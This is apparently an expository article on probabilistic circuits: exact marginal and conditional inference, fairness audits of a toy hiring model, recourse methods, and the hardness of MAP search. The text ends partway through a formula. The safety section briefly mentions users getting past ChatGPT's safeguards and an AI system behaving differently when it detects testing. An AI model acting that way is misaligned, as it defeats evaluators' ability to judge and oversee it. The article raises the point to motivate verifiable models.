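# Probabilistic circuits: exact inference and whether people can read the models

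## What is a probabilistic circuit, and what does "tractable" promise?

A probabilistic circuit is a model of a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. The same model can be used for many tasks. For example, a program with a good model of patient records can predict a diagnosis from test results, estimate a missing test result from the diagnosis, or flag a record that is very unlike the others. A circuit represents the distribution as a graph of arithmetic operations, whose nodes add and multiply the input numbers to produce a probability.

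Unlike most other learned models, circuits have a restriction on the shape of their graph. If the graph meets it, one pass through the arithmetic gives the exact probability of any description, whether complete or partial ("a hire, group unknown"). Most modern generative models can only estimate these probabilities. But researchers have trained circuits with millions of weights, and anyone who opens one finds a very large number of unlabelled sums and products. Exact answers don't guarantee that people can inspect such a model other than by querying it, although the two properties are easy to confuse.

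### The nodes, and one small circuit in full

A circuit has three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution over one or a few variables, such as a biased coin flip or a bell curve. A product node multiplies the values of its children, the nodes that feed into it. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's values, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The arrows between nodes never form a loop, and they all lead to a final node, the root, whose value is the circuit's output. A node's scope is the set of variables its value depends on. An input node's scope is the variables in its distribution, and any other node's scope is the union of its children's scopes.

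Take two yes-or-no variables from a hiring record. G records which of two groups an applicant belongs to, and H whether the employer hired the applicant. The root is a sum node with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Each of its two children is a product node with one input node for G and one for H. In the first component P(G=1) is 0.7 and P(H=1) is 0.8; in the second, both are 0.2. Writing $a_1, a_2$ for the input nodes over G and $b_1, b_2$ for those over H, the whole model is

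$$p(g,h) = 0.6\,a_1(g)\,b_1(h) + 0.4\,a_2(g)\,b_2(h).$$

For a complete case, say G=1 and H=1, the input nodes return 0.7 and 0.8 in the first component and 0.2 and 0.2 in the second. The products are 0.56 and 0.04, and the root gives 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.352.

Now suppose someone wants the probability of a hire whatever the group. By definition this marginal is a sum over complete cases, one with G=1 and one with G=0. But the summation over G can move inward:

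$$\sum_g p(g,1) = 0.6\,b_1(1)\sum_g a_1(g) + 0.4\,b_2(1)\sum_g a_2(g).$$

Each inner sum adds up one distribution over all its values, so it equals 1, which leaves 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. To compute this, we run the same circuit as before with every input node over G set to 1.

| Query | First component: G, H | Second component: G, H | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(G=1, H=1) | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.352 |
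| P(G=0, H=1) | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.208 |
| P(H=1) | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.2 | 0.56 |
| P(G=1) | 0.7, 1 | 0.2, 1 | 0.50 |

A conditional probability is the ratio of the outputs of two such runs. P(H=1 | G=1) is 0.352 / 0.50 = 0.704, and P(H=1 | G=0) is 0.208 / 0.50 = 0.416. In this toy model, the employer hires about 70 per cent of group G=1 and 42 per cent of group G=0.

Inside each component G and H are independent, so the dependence between them comes only from the mixing. An applicant with G=1 is more likely to come from the first component, where hires are common. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, shows that fixing some variables turns a circuit into another circuit of the same shape with new weights. To get the new weights, we multiply each old weight by the probability its component gave the evidence, then rescale. Here,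 learning that G=1 changes the root weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.84 and 0.16, so the probability of a hire is 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2, which is again 0.704.

The shortcut saves almost nothing with two variables. But if there are 50 yes-or-no variables and 30 are unobserved, computing a marginal from its definition means summing over $2^{30}$ cases, about a billion, while the circuit still needs only one pass.

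### Why one pass is enough

The derivation moved a summation past a weighted sum and then into one factor of a product. Each move depends on a property of the graph.

Smoothness requires all children of a sum node to have the same scope. Suppose a sum node without this property has two children, each with weight one half: an input node over G alone and an input node over H alone. Its values over the four combinations of G and H add up to 2, but setting every input node to 1 and running the circuit gives 1. This calculation undercounts because a child that ignores H contributes to both values of H but is counted only once.

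Decomposability requires the children of a product node to have disjoint scopes. Suppose a product node multiplies two input nodes that are both over G, one with P(G=1) = 0.7 and the other with P(G=1) = 0.2. The true total over the two values of G is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The pass gives 1 × 1 = 1 because it sums each factor over G separately, which includes impossible combinations such as G being 1 in one factor and 0 in the other. Poon and Domingos (2012) proved in *Sum-Product Networks* that the earlier kind of error always makes the total too low and this kind always makes it too high.

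When both properties hold, every node in the graph is a normalised distribution over its scope. This follows by induction from the inputs upward. Input nodes are distributions by assumption, a product of distributions over separate variables is a distribution in which those variables are independent, and a weighted average of distributions over the same variables is a mixture. Summing a variable out at the root means summing it out at each child whose scope contains it, and so on down to the input nodes, where the sum is easy. The computer stores each node's value for reuse, so the number of operations is proportional to the number of edges.

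The converse also holds. *Probabilistic Circuits*, a manuscript by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, proves that if the one-pass method gives correct marginals for every possible choice of weights, the graph must be smooth and decomposable. A particular circuit without these properties could still have some other fast method. Decomposability is the stricter requirement, because for discrete variables a program can make a decomposable circuit smooth with only a polynomial increase in size. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property".

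A kind of query is "tractable" on a family of models if an algorithm can answer every query of that kind exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the model. A circuit's size is its number of edges. Choi and colleagues stress that tractability is relative to the kind of query, since a model can be tractable for one kind but not another. Smooth and decomposable circuits are tractable for marginals and conditionals if their input nodes are.

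The definition puts no limit on how large a circuit may need to be to represent a given distribution. Also, "exact" means exact with respect to the model's own distribution, which may match the world poorly. "Garbage in, garbage out" is how Peharz, a keen advocate of these models, summarizes this second point.

### Determinism and structured decomposability

Two stronger properties make further queries tractable.

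Determinism means that for any complete input, at most one child of each sum node has a non-zero value. The hiring circuit is not deterministic, because at G=1, H=1 its two components have the values 0.56 and 0.04. A deterministic circuit for the same distribution has root weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Its first component allows only G=1, with P(H=1) = 0.704, and its second allows only G=0, with P(H=1) = 0.416. Determinism matters mostly for finding the most probable explanation, which is the most likely complete assignment that agrees with the evidence. Finding it is NP-hard on circuits in general.

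An example of structured decomposability needs more variables, so we add A for age and R for region. Plain decomposability lets one product node split the four variables into {G, H} and {A, R} while another node in the same circuit splits them into {G, A} and {H, R}. Structured decomposability rules this out by requiring all product nodes to divide their variables according to one shared vtree. A vtree is a binary tree with the variables at its leaves, and each branching point fixes one permitted way to divide the variables below it. This helps when combining circuits, because a program can multiply two circuits that follow the same vtree and get a circuit of manageable size.

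Older papers call smoothness "completeness" and determinism "selectivity" (Peharz, Gens and colleagues, 2016, *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*). A sum-product network is usually a circuit that is smooth and decomposable but not deterministic.

### Where the idea came from

Probabilistic circuits began as a way to speed up computation in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network has one node for each variable and arrows for direct dependence, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every setting of its parents. A reader can tell from the arrows alone which variables the model treats as independent given which others. The probability of a complete case is quick to compute because it is a product of table entries. Computing marginals, however, is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, and it can take exponential time even in a network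 with few edges per node.

In *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, first presented in 2000, Darwiche (2013) proposed turning a Bayesian network into a polynomial once, then evaluating that polynomial to answer each query. His smallest example has two variables, A and B, whose four joint cases have probabilities 0.03, 0.27, 0.56 and 0.14. He multiplies each probability by a switch for the value of A and a switch for the value of B, each set to 1 (on) or 0 (off), and adds the four terms. Turning off the switch for "A false" and leaving the others on gives the probability that A is true, 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30. The full polynomial has one term for every complete case, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Factoring can make it much smaller, and the factored polynomial is an arithmetic circuit. Darwiche's method builds the circuit in time that grows linearly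 with the number of variables but exponentially with the "width" of the elimination order, a measure of how interconnected the variables are. He also showed that one further pass through the circuit computes all the polynomial's partial derivatives, which give the updated probability of every unobserved variable.

At this stage a circuit was still the compiled form of some Bayesian network. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012, from a 2008 conference paper) described how to learn circuits from data, though they still corresponded to Bayesian networks. It penalised circuit size to balance accuracy against the computation needed for inference. In 2011, Poon and Domingos removed the need for an underlying Bayesian network. They asked under what general conditions a computer can efficiently evaluate the partition function, the sum over all cases needed to turn unnormalised scores into probabilities.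 They proposed learning a graph that is already in computable form and defining the distribution as the graph's output. Their condition on product nodes, consistency, was looser than decomposability, but the extra freedom turned out to help little. According to Peharz, any smooth and consistent circuit can be converted into a decomposable one that is larger by at most a factor linear in the number of variables.

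By the late 2010s the field had half a dozen formalisms that used much the same arithmetic under different names, including arithmetic circuits, sum-product networks, cutset networks and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. *Einsum Networks* (Peharz, Lang and colleagues, 2020) credits the common name "probabilistic circuits" to Van den Broeck and co-authors in 2019. Choi and colleagues supplied the shared definitions in a manuscript from October 2020 that is still unfinished.

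That manuscript has a short section on why circuits are not graphical models in the classical sense. Bayesian networks and circuits are both graphs that represent distributions, but their nodes and edges mean different things. In a Bayesian network, nodes stand for variables and edges encode assumptions about dependence, so the graph shows what the modeller assumed about the domain. In a circuit, nodes stand for operations and edges give the order in which to carry them out, so the graph shows how to do a calculation. Circuits allow fast computation, but their graphs are harder to read.

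Neural generative models support fewer exact queries than probabilistic circuits. Einsum Networks illustrates this with a set of medical measurements, some known, some missing, and some to predict. The task is to predict the last group from the first while averaging over every possible value of the missing ones, for any division the user chooses. Generative adversarial networks produce samples but usually have no density to evaluate. Variational autoencoders train on a lower bound on the likelihood. Normalizing flows and autoregressive models (which include large language models) give the exact probability or density of a complete case, but computing conditional distributions given an arbitrary subset of the variables is still hard. All four can approximate the answers by sampling, but this becomes unreliable for anything but simple queries. Ordinary classifiers avoid the difficulty by learning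 only the distribution of the label given the features, so they have no meaningful way to predict some features from the rest.

### Why safety researchers want explicit models

Researchers well outside the circuit literature also want models that a machine or a person can check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers can find failures, but they cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

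Their alternative has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model omits a way of causing harm, the system can be dangerous despite a flawless proof, so somebody has to be able to judge the world model itself.

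Later papers ask for much the same thing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models that allow formal analysis as well as prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds that an explicit representation of how the environment behaves offers a more structured path to transparency than an end-to-end policy, but warns that realistic output can lead operators to trust a model too much.

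A probabilistic circuit is explicit in the sense these proposals need, since a verifier can compute with it exactly. It is also much more limited in scope than a model of everything an AI system might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to express uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability, but an ordinary circuit represents a single distribution. (Choi and colleagues mention variants with intervals for weights, which represent a whole set of distributions.) Circuits are still a good test case for the hope that explicit models will be transparent, because they are about as explicit as learned models get.

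### Three senses of "inspectable"

Whether probabilistic circuits are transparent depends on what "transparent" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished several of its meanings. Three senses of "inspectable" matter for circuits, and they follow his distinctions fairly closely.

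**The model can be queried.** This is close to what Lipton calls post-hoc interpretability, or "what else can the model tell me?" Circuits are strong here. A 2022 tutorial by Vergari, Peharz and Choi, also titled *Probabilistic Circuits*, has a section headed "Inspecting behaviors" with integrals for predictions with missing data, fairness between groups and robustness to small disturbances. In the hiring circuit, an auditor can find the gap of 28.8 percentage points between the groups without looking at the weights. That number is exact for the model, whereas many post-hoc explanations of neural networks are approximations whose faithfulness is in doubt. However, it is only as informative as the query. Lipton recounts the case of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The association was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more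 aggressively. An exact query about asthma would have returned the lower risk but not the reason for it.

**A person can follow the computation.** Lipton calls this simulatability, meaning that someone could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This is easy for the hiring circuit, which has seven nodes and needs only a few lines of arithmetic. It becomes impractical as circuits grow. One example in the manuscript by Choi and colleagues has only four variables, yet it unfolds into 32 sub-circuits, one for each way of choosing a child at the sum nodes. Lipton notes that a large decision tree may still be easy to run by hand, since each prediction follows a single path from root to leaf. Computing a marginal in a circuit generally involves no such path, because every component contributes. Determinism helps a little, since with a complete input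 at most one child of each sum node is non-zero and a reader could ignore the rest.

**The parts correspond to things a person has concepts for.** Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is unrelated to the technical sense of decomposability for circuits, which concerns disjoint scopes. A circuit can be decomposable in the technical sense but not in Lipton's. Its input nodes have the names of variables, if the variables have names, but its sum and product nodes are unnamed.

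The two versions of the hiring circuit show how much these senses can differ. Both give the same answer to every query about G and H. In the deterministic version, the root weights are the two groups' shares of the applicants and the numbers below them are the groups' hiring rates, so anyone could label the parts. In the original, 0.6 is the share of a component that mixes both groups and has no obvious name.

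## Which questions can an auditor put to a circuit and have answered exactly?

In the two-variable hiring circuit, evaluating the circuit a few times gave hiring rates of 0.704 for group G=1 and 0.416 for group G=0. Smoothness and decomposability make it possible to answer many other questions with as little computation, and most of them reduce to one calculation.

### One calculation behind most of the queries

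For each variable $X_i$, choose a function $f_i$ that depends on that variable alone. A smooth and decomposable circuit gives the exact average of their product,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_1(X_1)\,f_2(X_2)\cdots f_n(X_n)\right],$$

in a single pass. Each input node returns the average of its own $f_i$ instead of a probability, and the sum and product nodes work as usual. The proof is the same as for marginals.

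The choice of functions $f_i$ determines the query. To compute a marginal, the auditor sets $f_i$ to 1 at the value of interest and 0 elsewhere, or to 1 everywhere if the question leaves that variable out. The function can also pick out a set of values or a range, as Peharz and colleagues note, so "hired, aged 40 to 65, region unknown" still takes one pass. Setting $f_i(x)=x$ for one variable gives its mean, and doing so for two at once gives $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j]$, which is used to compute their covariance.

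Conditions that tie variables together usually don't have this form. An auditor can still compute the probability of "over 50 or from the north", because it is 1 minus the probability of being neither. But "debts exceed income" isn't a product of single-variable functions, and the output of a separate classifier generally isn't either. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) proves that the average of a classifier's output is hard to compute even for logistic regression over a very simple distribution.

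In the table below, a pass takes time proportional to the number of edges, $e$ is the evidence, and $\theta_k$ is the weight a sum node gives its child $N_k$.

| Query | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $p(e)$, with unmentioned inputs set to 1 | One pass |
| Conditional | $p(y \mid e) = p(y,e)/p(e)$ | Two passes |
| Mean of one variable | $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ | One pass |
| Covariance of two variables | $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ | Three passes |
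| Class $c$ from some of the features | $p(c,e)/\sum_{c'}p(c',e)$ | At most one pass per class |
| Random sample given $e$ | Choose child $k$ with probability $\theta_kN_k(e)/\sum_j\theta_jN_j(e)$ | One pass up, one down |
| Every change to one variable in $e$ | $\partial p(e)/\partial\lambda_{X=x}$ | One pass up, one down |

To get all the means and covariances together, Peharz sends vectors and matrices through the circuit instead of single numbers, which makes each step more expensive. If a sum node's children have means $\mu_k$ and covariance matrices $C_k$, and $\mu$ is the weighted average of the $\mu_k$, the node's own covariance matrix is

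$$C=\sum_k\theta_kC_k+\sum_k\theta_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}.$$

In the hiring circuit, G and H are independent within each component, so their covariance is just the second term, 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.072. Dividing this by the variance of G, 0.25, gives the same hiring gap as before, 0.288.

### Missing features

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every feature, so its users fill gaps with averages or guesses. A circuit over the features and the label can sum out the missing features. In *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018) gave a circuit one root per class, which computes the probability of the features given that class. They reported that its predictions were comparable to those of neural networks of the time and far less affected by missing inputs.

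Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, isolated the circuit's contribution more carefully. They built an autoencoder, a model in which an encoder compresses each record into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the record from that code. They used a circuit as the encoder and a neural network as the decoder. In the image tests, the neural rivals used the same decoder, so any difference came from the encoder. As the researchers deleted more pixels, up to 95 per cent, the circuit version's error grew more slowly than its rivals' did. It also reconstructed records best on 18 of 20 tabular data sets with missing values.

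Summing out a missing value assumes that its absence carries no information beyond what the rest of the record shows. This assumption can fail in an audit. If applicants with a gap in their employment tend to leave the employment question blank, a blank is evidence of a gap, and the circuit's answer will not reflect that evidence unless some variable records whether the applicant answered.

### Samples, and every one-variable change

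Some questions are easier to answer from samples. To draw one, a program starts at the root and works down. At a sum node it picks one child at random according to the weights, at a product node it follows every child, and at an input node it draws a value. To sample under evidence, the program first makes an upward pass to adjust the weights. Given H=1, it picks the hiring circuit's first component about 86 per cent of the time, then draws G from whichever component it picked. The draws are independent and come from exactly the distribution the circuit represents.

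The last row of the table uses the switches that Darwiche attached to each value of each variable. Write $\lambda_{X=x}$ for the switch for the value $x$ of $X$. Then

$$\frac{\partial p(e)}{\partial\lambda_{X=x}}=p(X=x,\;e\setminus X),$$

where $e\setminus X$ is the evidence without its entry for $X$. One backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in a neural network, gives this number for every variable and every value. For an applicant with G=1 and H=1, it returns 0.208 for the record with G changed to 0, and 0.148 for the record with H changed to 0.

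An auditor can use this to find unlikely entries in a record. If the record has 50 fields, two passes compute how probable each entry is given the other 49. For the applicant above, the probability of G=1 given the hire is 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.208), or about 0.63. Derivatives with respect to the weights show how sensitive an answer is to them. For instance, moving 0.01 of weight from the second component to the first raises the overall hiring rate by 0.006. Second derivatives cover changes to two variables at once, but computing all of them multiplies the running time by roughly the number of variables.

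These numbers compare records with one another, so they don't show what the employer would have done if this same applicant had belonged to the other group, which is a causal question.

### The hiring gap as an audit query

The hiring gap generalises to any context $c$, meaning any partial description of an applicant:

$$\Delta(c)=P(H=1\mid G=1,c)-P(H=1\mid G=0,c).$$

With an empty context, this is the overall gap of 0.288. If it were zero, the decisions would satisfy demographic parity, a common criterion of fairness between groups. In a larger circuit, $c$ could be "over 50, from the north, qualifications unknown", and computing the gap would still take at most four passes. Finding the context with the largest gap is much harder.

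Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, used circuits to build parity into a model. The recorded decisions may themselves be biased. For example, data sets for predicting reoffending usually record rearrest instead. The model therefore includes a latent variable for the fair decision behind each recorded one, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the fair decision is independent of the sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. The second is that the recorded decision doesn't depend on the other features once the fair decision and the sensitive attribute are known. Without the second assumption, a model could fit the data well while its "fair decision" was unrelated to anything observed.

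The top of the circuit encodes both assumptions. It has four product nodes, one for each combination of sensitive attribute and fair decision, and a constraint on their weights keeps the attribute and the fair decision independent. An algorithm learns everything below these nodes from data. The fair decision isn't in the data, so training alternates between computing its probability for each record and refitting the weights. Both steps rely on exact inference.

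The table shows results on three standard data sets covering reoffending, income and credit risk. The first number in each cell is the discrimination score, the difference between the groups' average predictions on test data. The second is the accuracy against the recorded labels, which may be biased.

| Data set | Records | Circuit with latent fair decision | Circuit without it | Logistic regression with a fairness constraint |
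|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 60,843 | 0.009; 88.1% | 0.024; 87.7% | 0.007; 87.8% |
| Adult | 32,561 | 0.028; 82.2% | 0.084; 83.1% | 0.009; 78.6% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 0.056; 64.7% | 0.050; 68.0% | 0.034; 71.1% |

The latent variable clearly helped on the two larger data sets, but the third is too small to support conclusions. The constrained logistic regression had a lower discrimination score on all three, so that score isn't a reason to prefer the circuit. The circuit's advantage is that an auditor can query its model of how the bias arose. On the Adult data, the circuit gave a probability of about 0.6 that a woman whose fair label was positive had a negative recorded label, though this figure depends on the two assumptions.

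Choi and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the true fair labels, and found it about 17 percentage points more accurate than the constrained logistic regression. However, they generated the data from a circuit that satisfied their own assumptions, so the test favoured their method.

The model is built so that the discrimination score is zero under its own distribution, but the scores in the table are nonzero. The parity guarantee holds for real applicants only to the extent that the model's distribution matches theirs.

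### Recourse: what could a rejected applicant change?

Someone who is refused a loan may want advice on what would reverse the decision. Researchers call this advice recourse. It is easy to find changes that flip a classifier's output but describe a person who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A circuit trained on accepted applicants can score how plausible a suggestion is.

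In *PAR*, Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026) look for the most probable accepted applicant whom the classifier would approve and whom the rejected person could become. Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, so they train a neural network to propose answers, using exact likelihoods and gradients from the circuit. A short local search then improves each proposal. On the Adult data, 98.5 per cent of the final suggestions reversed the decision, and each took about 1.1 seconds. LiCE, an earlier method that puts a sum-product network inside an optimisation problem, reached 92 per cent in 17.7 seconds. PAR also has better plausibility scores, but the two methods' scores aren't directly comparable, because PAR groups numerical features into bins and each method's score comes from a model of its own version of the data.

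A second paper makes fuller use of exact inference. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, construct a whole distribution of suggestions for each rejected person. They take the circuit for accepted applicants and multiply its probabilities by a penalty for distance from the person's current record $x^-$:

$$\tilde p(x)\propto p^+(x)\prod_j\exp\!\left(-\delta\,|x_j-x_j^-|-\nu\,[x_j\neq x_j^-]\right).$$

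Here $\delta$ penalises large changes and $\nu$ penalises the number of changed features. The penalty is a product of single-variable functions, so one pass gives its exact average at every node. The program multiplies each sum weight by its child's average and rescales, which produces a new circuit of the same shape without retraining. It then conditions this circuit exactly on whatever the person can't change.

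The lender's classifier is a separate model, and the circuit cannot include its decisions exactly. So the program draws 10,000 samples and discards those that the classifier rejects or that break a known causal rule (more education takes time, so age must rise too). Between 18 and 71 per cent remain, depending on the data set. The program groups the remaining samples and returns one representative of each group. This takes less than a second per person on a laptop.

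The new method gave everyone in the test at least one usable suggestion, whereas LiCE gave none to about 11 per cent of people on the Adult data. LiCE's ten suggestions per person also tended to be near-copies of each other, while the new method averaged about four suggestions, with two or three distinct strategies among them. However, the new method's suggestions require people to change more. On German Credit, they altered nearly four features on average, against about 1.5 for LiCE. Strengthening the distance penalty reduces the changes, but on the Adult data it can leave many people with no suggestion. The plausibility scores favour the new method because they come from the same circuit that generated its suggestions.

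The results for rival methods also vary a lot between the two papers. On a third data set, Give Me Some Credit, LiCE's suggestions reversed the decision 6 per cent of the time in the first paper and 100 per cent of the time in the second. The papers set the classifier's approval threshold differently, which may explain the gap, but either way the comparisons depend on details of the set-up.

### Exact answers against sampling

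Most generative models can produce samples, so an auditor could estimate many of these quantities by counting. This works well for common events. About 9,000 samples from the hiring model would be enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of one percentage point.

To conclude from sampling, at 95 per cent confidence, that an event is rarer than one in a million, an auditor needs about 3 million samples without a single occurrence. An event with exactly that probability has a $(1-10^{-6})^N$ chance of not appearing in $N$ samples, and this falls to 5 per cent only at about that number. For one in a billion, the auditor needs about 3 billion samples. The circuit needs one pass in either case, and it also distinguishes an event with zero probability under the model from one that is very unlikely. Rounding error remains, although programs usually work with logarithms so that tiny products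 aren't rounded to zero.

Rare contexts cause a similar problem. An auditor may want to know the hiring gap within a group that makes up 0.01% of the population. If the model can only sample from the whole population, the auditor would have to draw about 90 million samples to get 9,000 from that group.

Sampling is more general because it can estimate the probability of any condition a program can check on a complete record, including "debts exceed income" and "the lender's classifier outputs yes". The recourse method therefore needs both techniques.

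### The limits of asking

Each question takes little compute to answer, but there can be too many to ask them all. In a marginal query over yes-or-no variables, each variable can be 1, 0 or left out, so $n$ variables allow $3^n$ queries. The hiring circuit allows nine queries. A circuit with 100 variables allows about $5\times10^{47}$, and a computer that answered a billion per second would need more than $10^{31}$ years to answer them all. The backward pass answers a couple of hundred queries at a time, which is too few to make a practical difference.

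An auditor therefore has to choose which questions to ask, based on what they already suspect. Someone worried about sex discrimination will query sex. If the model has instead learned to disfavour people from one region who have changed jobs twice, a query can show this exactly and immediately, but only if the auditor thinks to ask it. The answers to other queries may not reveal it. Braun and colleagues observe that most work on circuits treats them as "black-box probability models" that take an input and return a number, and an auditor who only asks questions uses the circuit in the same way.

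The auditor can also ask only about variables in the model. If the hiring data left out disability, the auditor can't query it, even if other features act as a proxy for it. The latent variables are little help, because the components they select usually have no names.

A latent variable may not represent what its name suggests. Choi and colleagues named one the fair decision and started training from the assumption that it equalled the recorded decision. When they started from random weights instead, some runs on the synthetic data swapped the variable's two values for the majority group, so "yes" meant "no" for those people. The average fit to the data was almost the same. An auditor who queried one of these swapped models for the majority group's rate of fair positive decisions would get the model's exact rate of fair negative decisions instead.

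## Which questions stay hard even on a circuit?

An auditor can compute the hiring gap for any context they name by averaging, which means adding up probabilities over everything the question leaves open. Finding the context with the largest gap is a different kind of problem because it requires searching for a maximum. One pass through the circuit is enough for averaging because a summation can move past weighted sums and into products. A maximum can also move into a product, since factors with disjoint scopes can be maximised separately, but it can't move past a weighted sum.

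### Swapping sums for maxima

The basic search problem is to find the most probable explanation (MPE), the most likely complete assignment that agrees with the evidence. A shortcut called max-product evaluates the circuit with each sum node returning its largest weighted child value instead of the sum. It then traces the children that gave those values down to the input nodes and reads off an assignment.

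Suppose a sum node has weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its first component always yields the value a, and the other two always yield b. Max-product compares the three weights and picks a, at 0.4. The most probable value is actually b, at 0.6, but max-product misses it because it never adds the weights of the two components that yield b.

A program could try every value of one variable, but it can't try every combination of values for 50 variables. The best assignment overall also may not be the best one for any single component.

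Determinism fixes this because when at most one child of a sum node is non-zero, the weighted sum equals its largest term. Replacing sums with maxima then doesn't change the result. In the example, merging the two b components into one with weight 0.6 makes the node deterministic, and max-product returns b.

### How hard is the search?

Conaty, Mauá and de Campos (2017) proved in *Approximation Complexity of Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks* that MPE is NP-complete even for circuits shaped like the hiring circuit, a single sum over products of input nodes. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

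The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. It builds a circuit with one variable and one component per point. In the component for point $i$, variable $i$ is always 1, its neighbours are always 0, and every other variable is a fair coin flip. The weights cancel out the differing numbers of coin flips, so the probability of an assignment is proportional to the number of points set to 1 whose neighbours are all 0. No two of those points are linked, so the most probable assignment identifies the largest unlinked set.

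Guaranteed approximations are hard too. On a mixture of $k$ such components, max-product always finds an assignment with at least $1/k$ of the best probability, because at least one component contributes $1/k$ or more of that probability. Conaty and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, unless P = NP. With one more layer of nodes, the unavoidable worst-case error grows almost exponentially with circuit size.

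Learned circuits are often easier than the worst case. Mei, Jiang and Tu (2018), in *Maximum A Posteriori Inference in Sum-Product Networks*, built an exact solver that fixes variables one at a time and uses marginals to rule out branches. It drops a branch if the assignments left in it have a combined probability no higher than that of the best single assignment found so far, since none of them can beat it. The backward pass computes every one-variable change, so the solver can check many branches at once.

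The solver was tested on circuits learned from 20 data sets, with 1,000 problems for each and a limit of ten minutes per problem. It finished every problem on six data sets, some on another six, and none on the remaining eight. It finished problems on circuits with as many as 1,556 variables and, on a different data set, as many as 147,599 edges. The number of variables was a poor guide to difficulty. The solver finished 980 problems on the data set with 1,556 variables, but only 201 on Jester, which has 100 variables.

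On the six fully solved data sets, max-product found the true optimum in 60 to 94 per cent of problems, depending on the data set, and took a few milliseconds. However, its output doesn't show when it has missed the optimum. A variant that keeps the 100 best candidates found the optimum at least 98 per cent of the time, in at most 2.3 seconds on average.

### Marginal MAP

The task in those tests, called marginal MAP, was to find the most probable values of about 30 per cent of the variables given the values of another 30 per cent, with the rest summed out. An auditor might use it to find the most likely combination of age and region for a rejected applicant, summing over their other attributes.

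Marginal MAP is believed to be much harder than MPE in Bayesian networks, because even checking one candidate answer requires solving a hard counting problem. On a circuit, that check takes one pass. Mei and colleagues showed that summing out the unwanted variables once and incorporating the results into the weights leaves an MPE problem on a smaller circuit. The two problems are therefore equally hard in theory on ordinary sum-product networks.

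On deterministic circuits, however, MPE is easy, but marginal MAP is still NP-hard. Summing out a variable can destroy determinism. In the deterministic version of the hiring circuit, the value of G determines which component is non-zero. Once G is summed out, both components give H=1 a positive probability, so max-product is no longer reliable.

A stronger property, marginal determinism, avoids this. It requires that, at every sum node whose scope includes any of the queried variables, the values of those variables alone determine which child is non-zero. Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, showed how to build circuits with this property for a chosen set of variables. They also proved that requiring it for two overlapping or separate sets usually forces the circuit to give some cases zero probability, regardless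 of the data. The designer therefore has to know, before training the model, which searches an auditor will want.

Other methods start from the circuit as it is. *Solving Marginal MAP Exactly by Probabilistic Circuit Transformations* (2021) shows that large parts of a circuit may be irrelevant to a particular marginal MAP question, and gives a method that removes them before solving it. In *Neural Network Approximators for Marginal MAP in Probabilistic Circuits*, Arya, Rahman and Gogate (2024) trained a neural network to propose answers in linear time. It did better than three standard heuristics of similar speed, including max-product, but like them it offers no guarantee.

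### Searching by sampling, with a certificate

*Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* (Shorvon, Mallmann-Trenn and Watson, 2026) offers a guarantee that may fail with a small, known probability. Its basic algorithm draws samples from the circuit given the evidence, computes each sample's exact probability, and keeps the most probable one.

The interesting part is knowing when to stop. Let $\hat p$ be the probability of the best assignment so far. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. If some assignment had probability above $\hat p/(1-\varepsilon)$, the chance of never drawing it in $M$ samples would be less than

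$$\left(1-\frac{\hat p}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^M.$$

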